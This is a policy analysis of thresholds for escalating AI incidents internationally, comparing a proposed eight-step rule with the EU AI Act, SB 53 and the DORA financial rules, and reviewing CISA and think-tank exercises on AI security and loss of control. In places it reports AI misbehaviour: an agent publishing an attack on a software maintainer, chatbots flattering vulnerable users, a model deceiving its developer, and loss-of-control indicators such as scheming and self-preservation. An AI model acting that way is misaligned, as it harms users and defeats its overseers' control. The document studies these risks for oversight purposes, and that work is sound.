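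The original outcome is also less certain than it looks. The authors say in their trace that Moltbook fixed the fault before anyone exploited it, but in the same row of the appendix they list as unknown whether a malicious intruder got in before Wiz did. Moltbook has the access logs that could settle this. If the logs showed an earlier theft, the real incident might resemble the second variant.

Step 6 causes another problem if read literally. It escalates any incident with confirmed harm in two or more countries. The authors had already accepted that the Moltbook leak harmed privacy, and the owners of the 35,000 email addresses almost certainly live in more than one country, so the incident should have escalated. The authors seem to have answered the step's general question, whether international coordination is needed, instead of its first sub-question. An alert is arguably the more sensible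 result, since Moltbook had already fixed the flaw, but the written rule would only produce one if step 6 required a minimum amount of harm.

### The alleged ricin plot

In November 2025, Indian authorities made arrests in Gujarat over an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison. They seized precursor chemicals and found evidence that someone had scouted target sites. The accused was a qualified doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that he had used an AI tool. The authors chose the case to see how their rule would treat a near miss with a weapon of mass destruction when AI's role, if any, was unknown.

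The authors discarded the ricin plot at step 1. In their variant, investigators confirm that an AI system helped produce the ricin, so the incident passes step 1, meets the first immediate trigger at step 3 and escalates. The missing evidence is the doctor's ChatGPT history, which they say Indian investigators and OpenAI hold and are unlikely to share. An international body applying the rule would therefore discard the plot without seeing the one record that might have led it to escalate.

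The written rule doesn't support this discard. Step 1 keeps an incident open when the evidence is incomplete and confidence is low, which describes the ricin plot. The authors ask in the appendix whether such cases need a "hold for investigation" status, but their description of step 1 already provides something close to it. The discard may come from the flowchart, which allows only "yes" or "no" at this step and discards the incident if the answer is "no".

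Another useful variant would have been one in which the chatbot gives the doctor only general facts about poisons. Step 3 would not apply, because it requires expert-level help. The plot could still count as a near miss of level 4 or 5, and if other companies' chatbots would give the same answers, the outcome would probably be an alert. The result would then depend on how good the help was, as well as on whether the doctor received any. Assessors would probably disagree more often about the quality of the help, and they would need someone with technical knowledge to read the chats.

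### Psychological harm from chatbots

The chatbot case did not begin on a particular day. OpenAI disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people by the paper's estimate, showed risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Elsewhere, the long version of the paper gives more than 560,000 for psychosis or mania alone, so at least one of the figures is imprecise. Reports involving several companies' products described hospitalisations and deaths.

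Step 1 was difficult because nobody can tell from a single conversation whether the person would have come to harm without the chatbot, so the walkthrough recorded medium confidence. None of the immediate triggers applied. Step 4 identified two causes shared across products: the tendency of different models to flatter users and reinforce their emotions, and the way people interact with companion chatbots. All the cases were therefore assessed as one cluster, using the 90-day window.

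In the appendix they rate the cluster's harm at level 4 because of the deaths, the hospitalisations and the number of people affected. That rating should have ended the assessment, but they continue to step 6 and say that the incident escalates because the harm spreads across borders and includes deaths, which are irreversible.

The evidence for that spread was indirect. OpenAI's estimate is global, with no breakdown by country, and the confirmed cases came mostly from American reporting and lawsuits. The authors inferred that the harm crossed borders because people everywhere use the same models. That inference is reasonable, and step 6 allows it, since an incident can be escalated without confirmed cases in two countries if the harm is spreading and irreversible.

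The authors' only variant is a sudden rise among a vulnerable group, such as children. This strengthens the case for escalation, but the incident already escalates, so the variant can't show where the answer changes. A variant with a tenth as many affected users, or with no deaths, would have been more informative. The authors call this kind of harm a standing condition, meaning that it continues, is spread over many people, and has no distinct start or end. Their rule would escalate it again every day the chatbots stayed in use, so an official could not tell from the answer whether the harm was getting worse.

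### A window that resets and an exclusion that hides the gravest case

The Russian campaign escalated, but the authors found that step 4 might have failed to connect its parts. Step 4 links incidents only if each one occurs within a set time window after the previous one. Suppose one adversary causes incidents on days 0, 80 and 200, and the 90-day window applies. An assessor would link the first two but judge the third alone, because it comes 120 days after the second, and its harm might be too small to escalate. Even if somebody proved on day 400 that the same agency had ordered all three, the rule would offer no way to reopen the expired windows.

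This is close to what happened. Analysts linked some of the Russian incidents months or years after they occurred, and three of the four incidents in the cluster left no meaningful signal in any AI developer's systems. The links came from VIGINUM, a French government agency, investigative journalists, and NewsGuard, a media-rating company that found ten major chatbots repeating the network's claims 33% of the time. The root causes at step 4 also describe what the AI systems have in common and do not include a shared adversary. The authors still answered yes at step 4, without showing that the incidents fell within the windows. Somebody applying the rule as the events happened could easily have answered no.

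A longer window would help with some campaigns. The EU's rules on digital incidents at financial firms count related incidents together over six months, which would join the second and third incidents in the example. A six-month window would also join more incidents that are barely related, and it would not help when the proof arrives a year later.

The authors estimated the harm in the military case at level 5, the most severe of the ten, but discarded the case at step 2 as out of scope. No variant of the case changed that result. According to press reports, Israeli forces used systems called Lavender and The Gospel to identify people and select targets, with about 20 seconds of human review for each of 37,000 targets. The Israeli military disputes this account. The authors say that several immediate triggers would have applied if the case had been in scope.

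Yet in the long version, step 2 excludes nothing, and every incident with a confirmed AI cause goes on to step 3 "regardless of domain". The short version resolves the contradiction by deferring to the exclusions in existing laws. The outcome then depends on which law the assessor uses, since the EU AI Act excludes military systems and SB 53 has no comparable general exclusion. The authors applied the exclusion less strictly to the Russian campaign. They considered one component, a military intelligence server, out of scope by itself but kept it in the cluster because its output reached commercial AI systems. They suggest that a future rule should refer grave military cases to another body and at least record them.

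### Which step caught the deepfakes?

The paper gives several accounts of how the deepfake and chatbot cases escalated. The long version first says that the deepfakes were "correctly caught at the harm severity gate". Later, the same section says that neither case reached level 4 in any category, and that cross-border spread "caused these to escalate, rather than the severity criterion". It also calls the severity step "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm.

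| Passage | Deepfakes | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Long version, first observations | Severity step | No step given |
| Long version, later observations | Level 3; cross-border spread | Level 3; cross-border spread |
| Long version, findings | Level 4 to 5 in total | No level given |
| Long version, appendix | Level 3; cross-border spread | Level 4; cross-border spread |
| Short version, first results | Severity step | Severity step |
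| Short version, later results | Level 3 | Level 3 |

The authors may have used the scale in two ways. One is to follow its descriptions closely. Those for level 4 refer to tangible outcomes, so humiliation or emotional dependence is hard to rate above level 3. The other is to judge the total harm, which puts millions of sexualised images at level 4 or 5. Both approaches are defensible, but a rule that escalates at level 4 has to specify which one to use.

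The disagreement doesn't change the outcome under the long version's rule, because both cases escalate at one step or the other. It does change the outcome under the short version's rule, which requires both level 4 and cross-border spread for escalation, so a level 3 rating should produce an alert. But the short version lists both cases as escalated while saying that neither reached level 4. A variant in which the deepfakes stay within one country would also have exposed the problem, because under the long version's rule they would still escalate at level 4 but probably not at level 3.

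The short version and the appendix also differ on other cases. The short version says the cyber-espionage triggered "immediate escalation", the name of step 3. The appendix says it escalated because of its severity and met none of the three immediate triggers, since Anthropic kept control of its model and stopped the campaign.

The agent that attacked the software maintainer is a harder case. Step 3 escalates an incident if the developer can't confirm that it is able to intervene. The authors answer that the developer could still intervene, although nobody had identified the agent's operator or underlying model. They then issue an alert at the near-miss step, which requires a narrowly averted incident, although the agent had already published its attack. Their reason, that similar behaviour could do severe harm if it spread to many agents, is a good one for warning other countries, but it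 is not in the written test.

One team produced all of these results by applying its own rule to cases it had studied for months. Assessors who know less about what the authors meant would probably disagree more. The long version cites a 20% disagreement between human and AI severity ratings in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, and calls that margin unacceptable for operational decisions. The authors don't report how often they disagreed with each other, or whether they rated the incidents separately before discussing them.

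### The design of the study

The authors wrote the rule, chose the incidents and judged the answers. They had no reference answers from anyone else, so when they write that a step "correctly" caught an incident, they mean the result matched their own view of what should happen. They also knew how each incident had turned out.

In the long version, the authors use the Russian campaign as their main example of why AI incidents are hard to classify, and say that these difficulties shaped the eight steps. The campaign also helped motivate the way they assess irreversible harm. They later cite it as one of the cases in which the rule performed reliably, but this is weak evidence because they designed the rule partly with the campaign in mind.

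None of the ten was a routine fault. Even the three discarded cases were a suspected terror plot, a school shooting and a military campaign. The study therefore can't show how often the rule would raise a false alarm over ordinary events.

The question about evidence at different times also remains mostly unanswered. For nearly every incident, the appendix lists missing data and often names who holds it, such as xAI for the full set of Grok images. It doesn't give a timeline of what each party knew on which day, so readers can't work out whether the rule would have escalated an incident in time to help. In the espionage case, Anthropic developed the model, detected the incident, investigated it and published the findings, and outside researchers could not verify its main claims. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado's summary for a general audience,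 recommends tracing more incident pathways and setting escalation points by who can observe what, and when.

Some of the findings don't depend on the authors' ratings. Under the text of step 4, an expired window stays closed, and under step 5b, three harms at level 3 never add up to a level 4. Any assessor would have lacked the chat logs in India and the access logs at Moltbook. The study is most convincing on problems like these, which appear as soon as someone applies the text to a real case. It offers much less support for the claim that the rule performed reliably.

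Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents can't represent every kind of AI risk, that other assessors might make different judgements, and that the comparison with existing laws dates from April 2026. They add that any severity scale involves value judgements, since it treats deaths, distress and damage to democracy as comparable, and tends to give more weight to harms that are easy to count.

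They call for tabletop exercises in which policymakers, AI developers and members of the public apply the rule to real incidents and variants of them, to see whether other people reach the same outcomes. The authors would then revise the steps that give surprising or inappropriate results. The revised rule would need a test on new incidents, because a rule adjusted until it gives the right answers on ten cases will do well on those ten.

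## Thresholds that the ten incidents showed to be hard to apply

Gomez and colleagues drew conclusions from the ten incidents about the AI Act and SB 53 as well as their own rule, but they had traced the incidents through their own eight steps, not through the text of either law. Their conclusions about the laws therefore come mostly from reading them, with the incidents as illustrations. The walkthrough was more informative about severity ratings, continuing harms and missing records.

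### Waiting for confirmed harm

Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights becomes reportable only after an injury, and nearly every item in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident also requires harm. But a developer may not know whether harm has occurred. Its logs may show that someone copied the weights, but not what the thief did next. It may also have a record of a chat in which its model gave expert advice on a nerve agent, but not know whether the user ever made any.

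Gomez and colleagues would escalate an incident without confirmed harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely unless someone acts, and no single party can see both the cause and the harm. Their three immediate triggers follow from these conditions, and they took the idea of such triggers from the World Health Organization's list of diseases that countries must always report. The EU's Code of Practice already treats stolen weights this way for companies that sign it, but it has no similar deadline for weapons advice that has hurt nobody.

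The walkthrough added little here because none of the ten incidents involved stolen weights, and only the invented variant of the ricin plot involved confirmed help with a weapon. The authors illustrate the gap with the Canadian school shooting. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account for violent activity but did not alert the police, because the chats did not meet its internal threshold of a credible and imminent risk. But violent chats are not among the three triggers, and the authors' own rule excluded this case at step 1. A trigger broad enough to catch it would also oblige companies to report many angry or morbid users who will never hurt anyone.

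Applying the proposed triggers also requires judgement. Someone has to decide whether an answer about toxins is "expert-level" or something a chemistry student could find in a textbook. The trigger for stolen weights applies when nobody has confirmed containment, but a company can hardly prove that no copy remains. Unless the rule specifies how much searching is enough, almost every theft of a dangerous model's weights will trigger escalation, which may be the intent.

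### One incident at a time

At the peak, users of X made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour with Grok. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might rate level 2 or 3 for severity, while millions together reach level 4 or 5. Step 4 of their rule adds incidents together by grouping related ones, but neither SB 53 nor the AI Act has a method for doing this.

Grouping the images would not make them reportable under SB 53. None of the law's four forms of critical safety incident covers sexual images that cause no bodily injury, regardless of the number of images or victims.

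In Europe, the rules might instead require too many reports. The AI Act sets no minimum number of victims, so a single image of one child could breach an obligation that protects fundamental rights. If the reporting duty applied to the image generator, 6,700 images an hour could mean about 160,000 reports a day. Grouping would combine them into one report that an official could read.

People can find a shared cause for almost any group of incidents if they describe it broadly enough. "A faulty software update", for example, covers a large share of all computer failures. But if the definition is too narrow, an adversary who uses three different models may appear to have caused three unrelated incidents. A group of incidents also needs its own severity rating, and the paper's inconsistent ratings of the deepfakes show how uncertain that rating is.

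### Legal terms and measurable proxies

The AI Act's definition includes infringements of obligations under EU law that are "intended to protect fundamental rights". Gomez and colleagues point out that before a company can apply this to an incident, it needs a list of those obligations, an account of what would breach each one, and a sign of the breach that it can observe in its own data. Developers also have difficulty assessing "serious harm to a person's health" because they rarely learn what happened to the person.

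One recommendation is to use measurable proxies for these thresholds, which legislators and the people who monitor AI systems would agree on before an incident occurs. For sexual deepfakes, a proxy might be the number of removal requests that a platform upholds in a day. An engineer could check that number in minutes, but it would leave out victims who don't know that an image of them exists, and the platform could lower it by hiding the request form.

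Discrimination is even harder to measure from complaints. An applicant whom a hiring system rejects because of her surname gets the same email as every other rejected applicant, so complaints could stay near zero even if the system unlawfully rejected thousands of people. Sending the system matched applications that differ only in the surname would reveal the problem, but responders are unlikely to design such a test in the first hour of an incident.

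Article 73 allows at least two days and accepts an incomplete first report, so the law doesn't require an answer within an hour. Proxies are more useful for an escalation rule, which has to work while other countries can still contain the harm. They are also safer when used to trigger a review than to decide a case. If the number of upheld requests passes a set level, somebody has to examine the case, but below that level the legal definition still applies.

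This difficulty, too, was identified by reading the statute, not by applying the AI Act's definition to the ten incidents clause by clause. The deepfake case could have been used to measure how far lawyers disagree, by asking several of them each to name the obligation that xAI had breached.

### Standing conditions

Psychological harm from chatbots is ongoing, so the authors' rule would escalate it again every day, while a rule that waits for a distinct event would never escalate it. The authors found this problem by tracing the harm through steps designed for separate incidents. A reader who thought only of hacks and thefts would probably have missed it.

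The proposed fix comes from finance, where banks expect some fraud every month and raise an alarm when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For chatbots, once somebody has identified a harm for the first time, the trigger would be an abnormal change in its rate, severity or distribution. Under the proposal, companies must agree on categories of harm and then monitor them continuously before anyone can set a tolerance.

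The published figures fall far short of this. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it counted suicidal planning or intent separately. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude for "disempowerment potential", which includes the potential to distort a user's view of reality or values. It found severe forms in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and mild forms in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The two results can't be compared, because OpenAI counted users, Anthropic counted conversations, and they were looking for different things. Anthropic also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but without an agreed tolerance nobody can say whether that rise should have triggered a report.

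Chance variation matters mainly for small companies. At a rate of 0.07%, a company that checks 100,000 users expects to find 70 affected, with a standard deviation of about eight (the square root of 70). A 10% rise, to 77, could easily be chance. A company that checks 10 million users expects 7,000, with a standard deviation of about 84, so a 10% rise, to 7,700, would be unmistakable.

The choice of baseline causes more trouble. If a company compares each month's rate only with the previous month's, a steady increase of 2% a month never triggers a 10% threshold, though it adds up to 27% in a year. If the number of users doubles while the rate stays the same, the number of affected people also doubles, from about 500,000 to a million, without triggering the threshold. A company may also find more cases because it improved its detection software, when nothing has got worse. A workable rule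 would need a fixed baseline, a limit on the absolute number of people affected, and a record of every change in the counting method.

Gomez and Machado's call for "acceptable baselines" for standing harms such as non-consensual deepfakes also raises a moral objection. A bank can refund stolen money, but nobody can undo the circulation of a sexual image of a child, and no rate of such images is acceptable. Officials could use a baseline only to decide when to involve other countries, while every image remains illegal. The problem is harder for chatbots because a rate of zero may be impossible among so many users, and whoever sets the tolerated rate decides how much harm can occur without triggering a new alarm. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers already make this decision implicitly, each for its own product. Continuous monitoring would also require companies to keep scanning private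 conversations for signs of mental illness.

### Severity, psychological harm and child victims

The walkthrough worked best as a test of the severity scale, because the authors found no reliable way to rate psychological harm on it. European rules cover mental harm in principle. The Code of Practice explicitly includes serious harm to mental health, but gives no scale for deciding what is serious. A psychosis without physical injury would not count under SB 53's provisions on stolen weights and loss of control.

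The scale also does not account for who the victims are. AI Forensics, a research organisation, found that nearly 10% of the Grok content it recovered showed minors in sexual activities, but the severity rating was the same as if every victim had been an adult. Gomez and colleagues want a modifier that raises the severity rating when victims are vulnerable. They suggest developers base it on the account flags they already use for safeguarding, such as a user's predicted age or signs of a mental health crisis.

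Account flags suit the chatbot case, in which the user is the person harmed. They would fail in the deepfake case, because the account belongs to whoever made the image, and the child in it may not have an account. To identify those victims, a company would have to assess who appears in the image. Even for chatbots, a company could lower its severity ratings by flagging fewer users. A modifier may also count the same harm twice if the scale already measures how badly each person was hurt.

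The scale also cannot combine harms across categories. Escalating any incident that reaches level 3 in several categories would be a simple fix, but ratings for privacy, rights and toxic content may all describe the same image, so the rule could count one harm several times.

### Records that no single party holds

The walkthroughs showed what evidence was missing for each incident, which could not have been learned from the statutes. In the chatbot case, AI companies have the conversations and hospitals have the admission records, but doctors are unlikely to record systematically that a patient had been using a chatbot. Public incident databases rely on English-language news, so they undercount harm elsewhere. The records of the Moltbook leak belonged to the company that ran the platform, which was not an AI developer in the usual sense, so a law that binds only developers might not apply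 to it.

Gomez and colleagues recommend listing the data that each trigger needs and who holds it, then arranging for a regulator or an independent intermediary to combine it. Until then, developers could share counts of incidents by category through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This would avoid handing over private chats, but the counts would be of little use unless every company used the same categories. Sharing counts also wouldn't have exposed the Russian influence campaign. Journalists and intelligence analysts pieced that together from separate evidence, so a rule that depends on such work needs a way for them to report their findings.

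Step 6 includes the question of whether the affected country can cope by itself, but no organisation has collected that information for AI incidents. The paper treats a lack of capacity as grounds for an alert, but its written instructions for the step never use the answer.

### How the EU's financial rules use numbers

European banks, insurers and other financial firms have applied some of these repairs since 17 January 2025, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). It requires them to report "major" computer incidents within four hours of classifying them as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of them. A second report is due within 72 hours and a final one within a month after that. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds.

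| Criterion | When an incident passes the threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparties and transactions | It affects more than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 of them; more than 30% of financial counterparties; more than 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions; or any client or counterparty of particular importance to the business or the market |
| Reputation | The media report it, different clients complain repeatedly, or the firm is likely to break regulatory requirements or lose clients with a material effect on its business |
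| Duration and downtime | It lasts more than 24 hours, or a service that supports a critical function is down for more than two hours |
| Geographical spread | It has an impact in two or more member states |
| Data losses | The effect on data harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements, or an intruder gains access that may lead to data losses |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses exceed €100,000, or are likely to |

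To qualify, an incident must affect a critical service and usually pass at least two of these thresholds. The exception is a successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses. It needs no second threshold, and the regulation counts it as affecting a critical service. The European Commission explains that such intrusions can have serious consequences even if nobody knows the effects yet. This condition is clearer than "expert-level" advice, and it doesn't require confirmed harm, which is what Gomez and colleagues want in a trigger for stolen weights.

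The variants in the table below show how the combination works. A bank's payment app fails for three hours, affecting 80,000 of its two million clients, all in one country, and less than 10% of its transactions. The failure costs €20,000.

| Fact changed | Thresholds passed | Major incident? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Downtime | No |
| A news site reports the failure | Downtime, reputation | Yes |
| Some of the clients are in a second member state | Downtime, geographical spread | Yes |
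| The failure lasts 30 hours | Duration and downtime, which count as one | No |
| The app keeps working, but an intruder gets into the payment system and could take data | Malicious access | Yes |

The incident becomes reportable if a short article is published about it, but not if payments stay down for 27 more hours. So long a failure would almost certainly bring complaints or press coverage and so pass a second threshold, but the incident would then be reportable because of the publicity, not the length of the failure.

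Smaller incidents count together as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and collectively meet the criteria. In their long version, Gomez and colleagues describe the rule as requiring the same cause "or" the six-month window, which would combine unrelated failures that happened within six months of each other. The regulation doesn't specify how to add the incidents up, for instance whether a client who loses access twice counts once or twice.

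### What firms and supervisors reported

*DORA Incident Reporting* (2025), from the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a trade body whose members include large banks, describes its members' first two quarters under these rules. AFME complained that minor incidents were exceeding the thresholds, and that some national authorities had told banks not to count incidents over the thresholds as major. It considered the wording on recurring incidents too broad, because "change management" could be the root cause of failures in different controls and services. Banks could not estimate costs in time, since one incident's share of a company-wide expense is hard to isolate. They also didn't know whether a post on social media counted as media coverage. AFME wanted the EU to abolish the rule on recurring incidents and the criteria for duration and cost.

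Gomez and colleagues cite this paper as one of the inspirations for their walkthrough, but they call DORA's thresholds "calibrated to operational realities", which is almost the opposite of what the banks reported. AFME has an interest in fewer reports, and it gives no count of the minor incidents. The European Supervisory Authorities, which supervise banking, insurance and securities markets in the EU, provide better evidence in their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). The report covers 3,383 major incidents and excludes about 15% of those notified because their final reports had not arrived by the cutoff date.

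Almost 60% of the incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any. About half of the reports gave costs of zero or below €1,000, and another 15% left the field blank. The supervisors suspect that some of the zeros are mistakes, because firms should have counted staff time spent on the incident. Some firms entered dates where the form asked for the sums they had recovered.

The European Supervisory Authorities suggest that quick detection and a good response kept the damage small. *DORA Incident Reporting* (AFME's 2026 reply to the supervisors) concludes instead that the thresholds are "only loosely aligned with actual impact". Both explanations fit the figures. A thousand clients may also be a large share of a small firm's business, which is why DORA uses percentages as well as absolute numbers. The supervisors' data can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it contains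 only incidents that firms classified as major. To find major incidents that the thresholds missed, somebody would have to sample the incidents that firms decided not to report.

Requiring an incident to meet two thresholds does little to limit reporting when nearly every incident meets one of them. AFME says its members routinely found that any incident passed the geographical threshold, because large banks operate in many countries. An incident at such a bank therefore needs to meet only one other threshold. AI companies would have the same problem with any threshold for cross-border spread, since most of them offer their models worldwide. AFME asks for a minimum of three member states, which would make little difference to a company with users in all 27.

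Grouping within one firm does not prevent duplicate reports across firms either. On 27 February 2025 a storage fault halted TARGET2, the euro area's system for large payments, for about 10 hours. Every firm for which the failure qualified as major had to report it, which contributed to a visible peak in the monthly figures. DORA lets an outside supplier report on behalf of several clients under certain conditions. An AI reporting rule would need a similar provision if one faulty model disrupted hundreds of the companies that use it.

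AFME also questions what the reports are for. Authorities need a few facts quickly and few false alarms if they want to intervene during an incident, but they can tolerate more reports of minor incidents and wait for details of costs and causes if they want to study trends. DORA's thresholds serve both purposes, although the four-hour deadline makes little sense for studying trends.

### The case for broad thresholds

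Some of these problems are reasons to leave a threshold as a phrase, such as "serious harm", and rely on judgement. Legislators can't list every way an AI system might hurt people. Gomez and colleagues criticise SB 53's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion because they would exclude a data breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 users. Those figures are not SB 53's general threshold for reporting, but the criticism illustrates how a number leaves out kinds of harm that it wasn't written to count. Too few AI incidents have been recorded, also, to show where a number should be set.

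Numerical thresholds can also be gamed. A company that must report when 100,000 users are affected has a reason to define "affected" narrowly, or to treat one long failure as two short ones. These thresholds still require judgement. AFME says its members make subjective estimates and draw artificial distinctions to fill in the costs under DORA. They end up debating how much of an engineer's salary to attribute to an incident, which is less useful than debating whether the incident was serious.

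Broad thresholds are weak because the company usually applies them first and has a commercial reason to find that the harm wasn't serious. A cautious developer may report everything while a bold one reports almost nothing, and the regulator will find it hard to prove that the bold one broke the law. A fixed numerical threshold at least makes some failures to report obvious.

The better design is probably a broad duty to report any serious harm, with numerical thresholds above which a company must always report. A company would still have to report serious harms that fall below them. Companies may still come to report only the incidents that exceed the thresholds. A regulator could check for this by giving company staff a few cases in which the harm is plainly serious but every figure is below its threshold, such as a chatbot that drives one user to suicide.

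## Exercises with AI companies and US agencies, 2024 and 2025

Gomez and colleagues did a desk study, without the people who would have to make the decisions in a real incident. Two American organisations had already run exercises with such people or stand-ins for them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in 2024, and a think tank ran two on loss of control in 2025. Both wanted to see how organisations would cooperate in a crisis, which an exercise can show without testing any written threshold.

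### CISA's two exercises

On 13 June 2024, more than 50 AI specialists from companies and governments spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, talking through a simulated attack. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership for planning with industry, led the exercise, which the agency described as the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir took part, as did several firms that sell security for AI systems. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice also took part. Anthropic and Google are not among the named participants, although the participant list also includes unnamed "other leading technology firms".

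The scenario was a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA did not disclose the details at the time. Axios reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) that this was standard practice. The agency has since put scenarios from the series on its website so other organisations can reuse them.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, hosted the second exercise later in 2024. Participants included infrastructure companies that were building AI into their operations, and they tested a draft playbook for sharing information. CISA counted about 150 specialists across the two exercises, so the second was probably larger.

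CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four objectives: exploring opportunities to share information, examining how companies respond to a multi-stage incident, finding weaknesses in response plans, and assessing what government and industry need from each other. A group could achieve all four even if its members disagreed about whether the simulated attack met a written definition of a reportable incident.

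The clearest published finding comes from Clayton Romans, the collaborative's associate director, who told Axios that the exercise helped CISA work out whom to call at each company after an AI incident, and helped the companies work out whom to call in government. Knowing whom to call matters when a warning is due within 24 hours. Kyle Wilhoit of the security company Palo Alto Networks said the discussion also identified possible future threats.

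Participants disagreed about whether AI incidents need new procedures. Some told Axios that an attack on an AI system needs a different playbook from an ordinary hack. Another, josephtlucas, argued in *Thoughts* that fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and finance already have processes and information-sharing structures robust enough to adapt to AI. He supported CISA's AI programme but thought the largest gains would come from detecting intrusions sooner.

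Both views are plausible because "AI incident" covers very different events. Stealing a model's weights is data theft, so a company's existing security team would mostly know how to respond. If a model deceives its developer, there may be no intruder to find or stolen file to trace, and the security team may not be the first to notice. CISA's exercises dealt with cybersecurity, so they were closer to SB 53's provision on stolen weights than to its provisions on loss of control and deception, for which there has been less practice.

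### A playbook without a duty to report

CISA had planned to publish an "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" by the end of 2024. It came out in January 2025 as the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. In it, CISA asks AI providers, developers and adopters to share actionable information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and explains how it may use that information.

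The playbook is broader than the reporting laws because it includes vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that somebody could exploit, whether or not anyone has. If a developer found a flaw that would have let thieves copy its model's weights, and fixed it in time, the developer could tell CISA under the playbook but would have nothing to report under SB 53, which requires an actual theft and an injury.

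All of this sharing is voluntary, so a company that keeps a serious incident to itself breaks no rule in the playbook, and an exercise based on the playbook can't find a reporting violation. The second exercise, unlike the first, tested a written draft. It could show whether staff understood what to send and whether CISA's side of the arrangement made sense to them. But the draft covered how to share information, and the exercise had no legal threshold to apply.

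The participating companies were also unusually cooperative. They had chosen to attend, and many gave enthusiastic quotes for CISA's press releases. A reporting law matters most for companies that would rather stay silent, and those companies are unlikely to volunteer for an exercise about sharing information.

CISA could learn more from the same scenarios by asking each company to write down privately, at each inject, whether it would contact the agency. If one company would call after an unexplained transfer of data and another only after investigators had confirmed a theft, the difference would show how much a voluntary scheme depends on each company's own threshold. The companies could then answer again under the rules of SB 53.

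### What has become of the programme

CISA called the playbook a "living document" and promised regular updates. However, its web page on the exercises lists only the two from 2024 and still describes the playbook as forthcoming.

IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of CISA's workforce, left in the first months of President Trump's second term. Virtually all of the agency's senior officials had gone, according to an internal memo. The White House has since announced that it had added more than 200 people to essential roles at CISA and expected over 400 more in the coming months.

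These departures probably weakened the most concrete result of the 2024 exercises, a list of contacts that is only useful while the people on it are still in their jobs. Companies have staff turnover too. A drill could check in an afternoon whether the contacts are current by having each side call the other's emergency contact without warning.

CISA also reorganised its work with industry in July 2026 by setting up ANCHOR-CI, a framework of councils through which infrastructure companies and government share information and advise the Department of Homeland Security. Edwards (2026) reports in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* that the framework has an initial term of two years. It is meant for advice and coordination, so it does not replace a reporting rule.

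In October 2026 CISA released its *CISA 2030* strategy, in which it promises to modernise planning and exercises and to coordinate nationally on securing new technologies, including superintelligence. The summary in Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical* (2026) mentions no specific plan for a third AI exercise. CISA has 180 days to submit an implementation plan, so its intentions may be clearer by the spring of 2027.

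### Loss of control at a frontier company

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran exercises on loss of control of AI, which CISA had largely left out. On 8 April 2025, during a symposium at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies in Washington, its staff gave participants ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how the scenario then grew to include signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

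Participants played parts of the US government, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors such as China. Under time pressure, they had to judge whether the intelligence was reliable, choose a proportionate response and consider how to contain the danger. The institute lists only government roles. If nobody played the company, then nobody had to decide whether engineers' suspicions were strong enough to report to the government, and a reporting law depends on that decision.

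The institute ran a second exercise on loss of control in June 2025. Its publications draw somewhat different conclusions from the two exercises. After the first, it wrote that current models of crisis response may not be equipped for the speed and ambiguity of AI-driven threats. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) present the exercises as a test of their working group's belief that policymakers know far less about loss of control than AI companies and researchers do, and they conclude that this gap exists. In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology went further in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), stating that the exercises had shown that monitoring and response mechanisms lag well behind the capabilities of AI models.

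A tabletop exercise can support the first two conclusions, because the organisers can see people hesitate, misunderstand the danger or disagree about who is in charge. It is weak evidence about monitoring, because the organisers gave participants their intelligence, so no monitoring system had to detect anything.

One attendee, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and he doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. If he was right, the participants had no written threshold to test, and the exercise could only help show why they needed one.

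### Six warning levels

In February 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed a set of warning levels, drawing on the exercises, four closed meetings of the institute's working group, and interviews with researchers and engineers. They define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results.

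The method comes from intelligence agencies, which watch for early signs of an attack. An "indicator" is a behaviour that would be worrying if observed, and an "indication" is documented evidence that it has happened. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, gradual drift in a model's behaviour, and "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system learns the wrong goal but performs well in training. In one experiment, an AI agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and kept running to the right.

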